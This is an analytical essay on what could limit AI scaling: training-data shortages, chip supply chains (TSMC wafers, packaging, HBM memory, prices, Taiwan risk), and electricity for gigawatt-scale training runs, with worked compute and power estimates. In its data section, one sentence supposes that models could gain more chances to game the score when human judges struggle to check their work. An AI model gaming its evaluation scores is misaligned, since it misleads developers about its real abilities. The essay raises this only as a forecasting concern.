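Forethought's September 2026 essay distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of the same kind of data, such as further coding tasks at the same difficulty. In a shortage of quality, it needs better examples of skills it already has data for. In a shortage of coverage, it needs data on skills its existing data doesn't cover, such as running machines in a factory. Reinforcement learning helps most with quantity, since one task yields many attempts.

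The quality of training data may become harder to improve once models are better than the best people at a task. Until now, developers have mostly raised it by filtering out poor text, paying better experts and building tasks out of software that skilled people wrote. These methods all rely on existing human ability, so beyond that level developers have to create better examples from scratch. Forethought calls the level of the best people the human-quality ceiling and expects progress to slow when AI passes it.

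The essay's author does not expect progress to stop there, mainly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. An expert can build an environment for a task beyond their own ability, and a successful attempt is then better than anything a person could have demonstrated. A model can also produce a better answer by spending longer on a problem, and developers use that answer to train the next model. The mathematics results support both points.

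The author also considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up without needing more chips. In the essay's example, progress from human-level AI to somewhat better AI would take four months without a data problem, and the next step to superintelligence would take one month. If the lack of human examples made each step 50% longer, they would take six months and a month and a half, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

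This depends on the handicap staying about the same at each step. It might in mathematics, since Lean works equally well however clever the proof is. In subjects where people judge the results, the handicap would grow if checking got harder as the work moved further beyond the judges' abilities, as it may, giving models more chances to game the score. The essay also notes that data in many areas has already come close to the best human work. If progress there has not slowed, the ceiling probably matters less than the argument implies.

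### Transfer to other subjects and longer tasks

Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics and code did not make models better at everything, so a shortage of data on other skills may still matter. They trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training helped with code but did not improve its results on every test.

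Ord's explanation is that pretraining covers every subject people write about, so a larger model used to improve at many things its developers had never considered. Reinforcement learning provides far less information and concentrates it on the chosen tasks. Similarly, training DeepMind's earlier game-playing programs on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

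This bears on Cotra's uncertainty about horizon length, or how long each trial has to be. At a person's reading speed, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 minutes, and one of a million tokens takes about two and a half days. If each attempt gets a single score, both lengths fall within her medium-horizon range of 17 minutes to 12 days. By her formula, training a model with 14 billion parameters would take about 220 billion trials. Cheng and colleagues improved a model of that size with 1.6 million attempts, about 140,000 times fewer.

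The model could learn from so few examples because pretraining, in which each prediction gets immediate feedback, had already taught it most of what it needed. Cotra had thought this possible, and the result makes her short-horizon scenario more plausible for mathematics and software. It does not show that a model could learn every important skill from so little data. The experiment raised scores on existing tests, while Cotra was asking what it would take to transform the economy.

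Models can also complete longer tasks than before. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks they could finish, measured by how long a person would take, had been doubling every seven months. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on half of the tasks that took people about an hour and a half. This growth is partly due to skills carrying over from shorter tasks, but developers have also been lengthening the training tasks. Erdil and colleagues reported that attempts at the hardest tasks had grown to around 100,000 tokens, from about 20,000 on a standard coding test released a year earlier. We therefore can't tell from this trend how far training on short tasks alone would have taken the models.

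Projects that last months are harder to learn from. The writer Steve Newman, quoted by Ord, calls one bit of learning per month "a slow way to make progress". Simulated projects can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, but a clinical trial or a new business cannot, and its outcome may depend as much on luck as on the model's decisions. Developers can instead score the intermediate steps, as people do, but then they need someone who knows which early steps lead to good results.

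Forethought replies that AI will eventually find ways of learning from as little experience as a person needs. If a thousand people in each job then recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience of that job, which should be plenty. But the argument depends on AI research to produce those methods, and that research requires good judgement about which experiments to run, a skill with little training data and slow feedback. The author accepts that if reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly, a lack of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

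## Chip supply: wafers, packaging and memory

Repeating text, rewriting it and training by reinforcement learning all use extra computing to make up for missing human data, so they increase the demand for chips. A few companies make the essential parts of those chips, and new factories take years to build, but Bio Anchors treated chips as something a developer could always buy.

Forecasters often count chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their top speeds on 8-bit numbers with the H100's. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data.

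### From wafer to server

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but do not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, using silicon discs 30 centimetres across, called wafers. Lithography machines project the circuit patterns onto each wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that use it. On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said he expected no bottlenecks in the company's expansion, because it plans well ahead with its toolmakers. In October he described equipment supply as tight, according to the transcript of that month's call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

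A finished wafer sells for roughly $16,000 to $22,000 and yields dozens of usable AI processors. Epoch AI estimates that 15% to 50% of the processors on a wafer fail testing, with larger ones failing more often. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new generation of manufacturing technology, build factories for it and reach full production. Adding a factory for an existing generation is quicker. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, which it expects to begin production in the first half of 2028.

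The processor then needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while Nvidia's B300, which took over most of its sales in 2025, has 288.

Joining processor and memory is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version is CoWoS. TSMC sets the parts side by side on a thin layer of silicon whose wiring is much denser than ordinary packaging allows. Packaging takes about eight weeks, including final assembly and testing. If it fails, TSMC has to discard the processor and the memory too, although the older version of CoWoS succeeds at least 95% of the time. New packaging lines need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

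Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers, along with networking, cooling and power equipment. Shortages can occur at this stage too. An analyst on TSMC's October call mentioned tight supply of the lasers used in data centres' network connections.

### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but industry analysts estimate it.

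| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to the four big American chip designers. In the last quarter of 2024, they used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and about 64% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A year later, they used 84% of the packaging capacity and 97% of the HBM. During that year, TSMC had nearly doubled its packaging lines, and each new chip needed far more memory than the one it replaced.

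TSMC was still short of packaging capacity in July 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of that month's earnings call. The 84% figure is consistent with a shortage, because other companies use some of the remaining capacity and the estimate has a margin of error.

Advanced wafers were easier to obtain because AI chips used only about a tenth of them in 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest, and Apple alone probably took more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI chip designers together. An AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker instead of waiting for a new factory.

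That reserve is now shrinking. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses the 3-nanometre process, as do some of the latest Google and AMD chips. SemiAnalysis, in posts collected by the aggregator PulseAugur, estimates that AI will take about 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These are one firm's estimates, but TSMC also told investors in January 2026 that it considered its own wafer output the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

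Once AI chips use nearly all of a manufacturing process's capacity, their supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, gets more wafers out of existing ones or makes each wafer more useful. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by 8% a year between 2014 and 2023. Epoch AI thought capacity could grow by 27% a year if TSMC raised its investment by 50% a year.

TSMC has a capital budget of $60–64 billion for 2026, with 70–80% for advanced processes and 10–20% for packaging, testing and related work. It is building nearly 20 factories and expects to more than double the capacity of its newest process, 2-nanometre, in 2027. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Even so, chief executive C.C. Wei said in October that demand was still far ahead of supply. He could not tell whether the gap would narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts, as 郑 (2026)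 reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is made by stacking chips of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and the same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM. They can increase HBM production quickly by making less ordinary DRAM, and much of the growth in HBM in 2024 came from this shift. A gigabyte of HBM uses more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because each chip needs space for vertical connections and a fault in one chip can spoil the whole stack. Moving a factory to HBM therefore removes more gigabytes of ordinary memory from the market than it adds for AI.

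AI companies can afford to pay more for memory. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's share rose from 46% to 69%. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

Consumers bear part of the cost. On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer and other price-sensitive markets. He repeated this in October, according to 张's transcript. According to Statementdog's summary of the January call, TSMC said that high-end phones and PCs were less sensitive to memory prices, so cheaper devices are probably affected more.

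Memory makers have diverted capacity from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but this has not met demand, so they also need new factories. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines.

### From packaging wafers to a training run

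Packaging capacity gives a rough idea of the largest training run that a year's chips could support. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, it averages 85,000 a month, or about 1.02 million for the year. The four American designers use about 85% of that, or 870,000 wafers.

Comparing a recent quarter's chip shipments with the packaging they used gives an estimate of the computing each wafer provides. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments for the last quarter of 2025 of 2.96 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD and 221,000 from Amazon, or about 4.4 million in total. With eight weeks between packaging and sale, these chips would have used about 160,000 CoWoS wafers, or one wafer for roughly every 27 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 870,000 wafers provide about 23 million H100-equivalents.

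No single developer gets all of these chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so 10% is a reasonable figure for one of them. Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 report that a developer could use 80% of its chips for training at the start of a large run. Applying both percentages leaves about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for the run.

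An H100 can perform about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 35% of this and lasts six months, or 1.6×10⁷ seconds, each chip performs about 10²² FLOP. The whole calculation is:

870,000 × 27 × 0.1 × 0.8 × (7×10¹⁴) × (1.6×10⁷) ≈ 2×10²⁸ FLOP

This is about 40 times the compute of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It counts only chips made in 2026, not those the developer already owned. Chip production is therefore unlikely to have determined the size of the largest runs so far. Developers have also needed chips for experiments and to serve users, and they would have to connect several data centres to use 1.9 million H100-equivalents at once. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which for a time had the most computing capacity of any, has about 700,000.

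The result is proportional to each factor. A developer with a fifth of the year's chips could train a model with twice as many FLOP, while a three-month run would halve the total. Compute per wafer is the least certain factor because the chips sold in one quarter do not exactly match the wafers that entered packaging shortly before.

### How fast the supply is growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was beginning to sell the H100 in large numbers. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July.

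More packaging explains only part of this growth. By the estimates above, TSMC could package about 1.6 times as many wafers in 2026 as in 2025. For sales to keep to the 2.5-fold trend, another factor of 1.6 would have to come mainly from more powerful chips. At the middle of the analysts' ranges, packaging capacity grew by about 87% during 2025 but only about 43% during 2026. If the slower pace continues, maintaining the trend will require larger improvements in each chip.

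Individual companies can grow much faster for a while. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPU chips and arranges their production, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix had shifted towards more powerful chips. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom then forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the following quarter, about twice its forecast of two quarters earlier. But TPUs use the same packaging lines and the same kind of memory as Nvidia's chips, so some of this growth may have taken supply from other designers, which makes the world total a better guide to how much computing will exist.

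### The 2024 projection and what followed

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI asked whether the chip industry could support much larger training runs by 2030. It assumed that production of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 20% of advanced wafers would go to AI chips. A single developer would own 10% to 40% of the chips, and its largest run would last two to nine months.

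On these assumptions, the median outcome was 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which TSMC used all of its most advanced factories for AI chips from 2024 onwards. In that case, the limit rose to between 10³⁰ and 2×10³¹ FLOP.

The report's near-term figures have turned out somewhat low. It cited forecasts that 1.5 to 2 million H100s would ship in 2024, but later data on spending and prices imply about 2.7 million, counting the similar H200. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year, which would have raised it from 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 87,000 two years later. Analysts now estimate 90,000 to 110,000 for that date.

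The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips around the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Adding the 23 million from the packaging example gives about 38 million by the end of 2026. The table shows how fast annual sales would have to grow from 2027 to 2030 for one developer to have enough chips for a large run by the end of 2030. It assumes that the developer uses 80% of its chips for the run and that nobody retires old chips.

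| Training run | If the developer has 20% of the world's chips | If it has 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10²⁹ FLOP | No growth needed | 1.4 times a year |
| 9×10²⁹ FLOP | 1.9 times a year | 2.4 times a year |

Sales could therefore slow sharply and still allow a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI considered likely to be possible by 2030. The median projection is harder to reach. A developer with a tenth of the world's chips would need nearly four more years of growth at about the present rate. The leading developers are increasing their share, which makes the projection easier to reach. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to increase their computing capacity about fourfold in 2026, faster than the industry as a whole.

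The training requirements in Bio Anchors are larger still. With the methods of 2020, the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP would take about a billion H100-equivalents working on one run for six months. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from 23 million in 2026, the industry would sell that many in a single year by about 2031. This assumes that the wafer and memory shortages don't slow growth, and the chips would be spread among many owners.

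### Prices during the shortage

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. A shortage could have slowed or reversed this decline, since sellers can charge more when buyers are competing for chips. But Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Even the low end of its 90% interval, 36% a year, is slightly above the 32% that Cotra's assumption implies.

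The following figures compare peak performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, with that of an H100 at its late-2025 price.

| Chip | When bought | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Early 2023 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | Early 2023 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | Late 2025 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Late 2025 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | Late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Late 2025 | 4.38 |
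| Google TPU v6e | Late 2025 | 5.88 |

Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and began selling the GB300 in volume in 2025. Performance per dollar rose 3.7-fold between the two, doubling about every 2.6 years, which is very close to Cotra's assumption. The average for all purchases improved faster from 2023 because most of the spending moved from the H100 to much better chips within two years. The longer comparison, from the A100 to the GB300, is probably the better basis for extending the trend.

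Performance per dollar improved unevenly, rising by only about 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024. The price of an H100 fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, even though newer chips had overtaken it. Prices per unit of performance fell quickly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. That move began in late 2024 and early 2025, when packaging was scarcest, so the earlier slowdown looks more like a gap between chip generations than an effect of the shortage.

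The difference between a chip's production cost and its selling price shows the scarcity more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200 cost $3,480, about an eighth of its selling price. In 2025, the four American designers spent about $52 billion on components, while buyers paid around $196 billion for AI chips. The difference also covers research, software and other costs, but much of it is profit. Google and Amazon avoid paying Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips, which partly explains why theirs look so cheap in the table. If supply caught up with demand, competition could lower prices considerably without any improvement in technology.

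Large margins also limit how much expensive memory raises the price of AI chips. HBM cost about $31.5 billion in 2025, or 16% of what buyers spent on AI chips. If its price doubled and buyers paid the whole increase, chips would cost about 16% more. At the recent rate of improvement, that would delay gains in performance per dollar by four or five months.

Cotra started from rental prices rather than purchase prices, which are only part of the cost of computing. Rents can rise when capacity is short, even while each new chip is better value than the last. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The fall in purchase prices may therefore overstate how much cheaper computing has become for developers who rent.

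Growth in computing has also come more from larger budgets than from cheaper chips. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold.

### Taiwan and export controls

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, so a war, blockade or major earthquake there could halt much of the world's production. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but over the next few years it will build 13 advanced factories in Taiwan and only five or six elsewhere.

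Existing chips would keep working. But if the world's stock of AI computing grows 2.5 times a year, about 60% of it at any time is less than a year old, so even a short interruption would noticeably slow growth. Replacing the lost factories and their trained staff could take many years.

American export controls have mostly changed who gets the chips. Restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a weaker chip designed for China, and it reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year while it waited for permission to export them. These chips used scarce memory and packaging without adding to anyone's computing capacity. However, a ban on HBM exports to China from December 2024 left more memory for American chip designers. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in the month before the ban took effect.

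China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing since 2022, including chips made in China, while the United States has received 72%. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total. Chinese chipmakers could eventually become a second large source of supply outside TSMC, but they would have to expand production many times over to make up for a stoppage in Taiwan.

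## Electricity: power plants, grid connections and large training runs

Chips can be used only where there is enough electricity to run them. Bio Anchors counted electricity as a small part of the cost of computing, which was reasonable when the largest training runs used less power than a big factory. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates that the cluster used to train GPT-4 drew 22 megawatts (MW) and that xAI's Grok 3 needed about 150 MW in 2025. The largest data centres passed 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), in 2026, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

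### From FLOP to gigawatts

This formula gives the power a training run needs:

Power = C × W / (T × S × U)

C is the run's training FLOP, T is its length in seconds, S is a chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. W is the number of watts the data centre needs for each chip. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another 10–30%. Epoch AI estimates the total at 1,700 watts per H100.

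Suppose a developer wanted to train a model with 2×10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI projected for 2030, using H100s for six months at 35% of their top 8-bit speed:

2×10²⁹ × 1,700 / (1.6×10⁷ × 2×10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 3×10¹⁰ watts, or 30 GW

The developer would have better chips by 2030. Growing at 26% a year, the slower of two past trends that EPRI describes, operations per watt would quadruple in six years and the run would need about 7.6 GW. The table changes one input at a time.

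| Input | Value in the example | Other values | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 6 months | 2 or 9 months | 23 or 5 GW |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 15 GW |
| Yearly gain in chip efficiency | 26% | 40% | 4 GW |
| Share of top speed achieved | 35% | 30% or 40% | 9 or 7 GW |
| Cooling and other site overhead | 20% | 10% or 30% | 7 or 8 GW |

The power needed depends most on the length of the run, which the developer can choose. Many recent large runs lasted around 100 days, and at that length the example would need 14 GW. Spreading the same training over more months lowers the power needed, but EPRI cites a calculation that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first.

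Epoch AI reached a similar estimate by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4×10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster that needed 27 MW. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected better chips to cut the power needed fourfold, 8-bit numbers twofold and longer runs threefold. Together, these would cut power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or about 6 GW.

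A training run of 10³¹ FLOP, the short-horizon median in Bio Anchors, would need about 380 GW under the same conditions as the 7.6 GW example. American power stations produced an average of 477 GW in 2023.

### Forecasts for 2030

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that one developer could get 1 to 5 GW at a single site by 2030, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the press had reported plans by Microsoft and OpenAI for a campus of up to 5 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, thought a 5 GW site would be hard to find but said some places could support 1 GW. Northern Virginia, the country's biggest data centre hub, had about 5 GW in total for nearly 300 data centres.

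A developer that trained one model across several sites could draw on more than one grid. Epoch AI estimated that American data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, the run could have 8 GW. Given the uncertainty in each step, the range was 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI called the estimate conservative because it assumed no more growth than utilities and analysts already expected.

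The 2025 white paper with EPRI instead estimates growth in power demand by dividing growth in training compute by growth in chip efficiency and run length. Compute had been growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. The white paper assumes that efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year, including a switch to 8-bit numbers, and that runs will lengthen by 10–20% a year. In the middle of those ranges, power demand grows by a factor of 4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6, each year. The largest run would go from needing around 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

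This is faster than the past growth of 2.2 times a year, mainly because training runs had been getting at least 26% longer each year and the white paper expects that to slow. The high end of the forecast would be too high if developers responded by accepting slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters, which they might. Epoch AI also cautions that the forecast does not model whether anyone can supply this much electricity. The 4–16 GW range therefore estimates how much power developers would want, unlike the 2024 ranges, which estimate how much would be available to them.

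### The largest sites in late 2026

The biggest operating sites have reached the bottom of the 2024 range for a single site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with 1,037 MW in November. xAI's Colossus 2 has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware's power, known as IT power, and cooling adds about 20–40%. Epoch AI estimates most of the figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

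New Carlisle's roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 8×10²⁷ FLOP in six months at 35% of their top speed. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 25 times as large.

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a slower doubling time of about 16 months. A site hosting the whole run in the 7.6 GW example would need 6.3 GW of IT power, so the record would have to double about every 21 months from Fairwater's completion to the end of 2030. That is slower than the recent pace, but no grid has yet supplied a single customer on that scale. Large aluminium smelters, which are among the most electricity-intensive factories, use about 1 GW.

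The 2024 estimate of the power available across several sites now looks too low. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, three times the EPRI white paper's assumption for that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Even if it had only half of the 30 GW, that was already 15 GW, half of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2030.

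### Generation, grid connections and equipment

People who call power a bottleneck may mean that a country generates too little electricity, that the grid cannot deliver it to a particular site, or that transformers and turbines take too long to arrive.

A worldwide shortage of electricity generation is unlikely this decade. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. A site drawing 1 GW all year uses 8.8 TWh, so meeting that increase would take about 53 GW of extra continuous output by 2030.

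Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI data centres in the United States could need 100 GW by 2030 if present trends continue, about a fifth of the country's average electricity output. The United States added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010, and at that pace it could add 100 GW in four years. In 2024, Epoch AI put the construction cost of a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture 95% of its carbon dioxide. Data centres were paying about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

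Data centres need electricity at night as well as during the day, so the time of generation also matters. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that record solar output on the main Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to nearly 30 GW in September 2025. Texas has plenty of electricity at midday, and the 1 p.m. price fell from 93% of the price in the most expensive hour in 2020 to 39% in 2025.

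Getting a grid connection takes longer than building most power stations. Before connecting a large customer or power station, a grid operator studies whether the network can carry the extra power and what it would have to upgrade. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) says the wait for a connection can be five to ten years in many places.

| What a developer may need | Typical wait |
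|---|---|
| Construction of a gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
| New transmission line | About 10 years |

By December 2024, large customers had asked ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to connect 63 GW of demand, about three quarters of it for data centres. The total reached 130 GW in April 2025 and more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the highest demand ERCOT had ever served was 85 GW. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

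Queues on this scale are a poor guide to future demand because they contain many projects that nobody will build. Those projects still delay serious ones, because the operator has to study every application. Several grid operators now ask for larger payments in advance and give priority to projects that are ready. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of stalled projects worldwide, including power stations and batteries as well as data centres. It estimates that better use of existing lines, and connections that let the operator limit supply at busy times, could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term.

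Equipment shortages affect developers whether or not they use the grid. In 2024, Epoch AI wrote that electrical transformers could take up to two years to arrive. In 2026, the IEA gives an average of two to three years and reports rising prices. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 as electricity demand grew in many industries. A turbine ordered today may take five years to arrive, so construction times of under two years apply only to companies that already have one on the way.

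### Ways around the grid, and what they cost

The cost of each alternative is easiest to judge against the cost of the data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a site with 1 GW of server power costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Such a site draws about 1.2 GW including cooling.

A developer can build its own gas plant on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. xAI installed gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis because the local grid had too little capacity. Ostrovsky writes that the company brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. xAI reportedly used turbines without pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

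A plant that serves only one data centre has to be larger than the average load, because the servers' demand can change by more than half of the site's capacity within a second and there is no grid to supply power if a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that the developer has to build 30–70% more capacity than the data centre needs. At $900 per kilowatt, the whole plant would cost $1.4–1.8 billion for the 1.2 GW site, or 3–4% of the site's cost. Turbine prices have probably risen since 2024, but even at twice the price the plant would be a small part of that cost.

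Delivery times are a bigger obstacle than cost. The IEA slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) count 47 GW of planned on-site gas projects for American data centres. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15–27 GW worldwide by 2030.

A developer can also build next to an existing power station, as Amazon did at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but few suitable stations have power to spare. Two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 MW from the plant and tried to limit it to the 300 MW it was already buying. They argued that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of the cost of the grid. New reactors are a slower option because they still have to be built. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that conditional agreements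 to buy power from small modular reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW.

Batteries can absorb the sudden swings in a data centre's demand and store solar power for the evening. Most run out after a few hours, so they can't power a training run through a cloudy week. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of battery storage by 2030. One operator recently ordered a battery that will hold four times as much energy as the previous record.

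Grids are built for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW without new power stations if data centres partly shut down at peak hours, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. That is equivalent to a full shutdown for about 22 hours a year. If the $44 billion site lasts five years, each year of use costs $8.8 billion, and 22 lost hours cost about $22 million.

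Moving AI work between regions poses considerable technical problems, particularly for training, which needs a steady supply of power. It is easier when a model is answering users' questions. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* describes advice to the US energy department that operators could route some of this work to less busy grids with little effect on users, but that developers will still need new sources of reliable power.

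A training run can be split across several sites, each processing a different part of the training data, as long as the sites regularly exchange the resulting changes to the model. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's groups of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, as examples of growing interest in multi-site training.

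Epoch AI does not expect the delay from longer distances between sites to limit runs of this size, but the amount of data the sites have to exchange could. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending each update through a single top-end 2024 network switch would take about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3×10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can install many switches and fibres in parallel, and with the capacity Epoch AI expected by 2030, the limit rises to between 3×10²⁹ and 2×10³¹ FLOP. The extra fibre costs little compared with the chips.

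In 2025, Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10 GW training run split across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 830 MW, roughly what the three largest sites already have. Splitting the run doesn't reduce the total power it needs, and the developer has to obtain a dozen grid connections instead of one. Epoch AI expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

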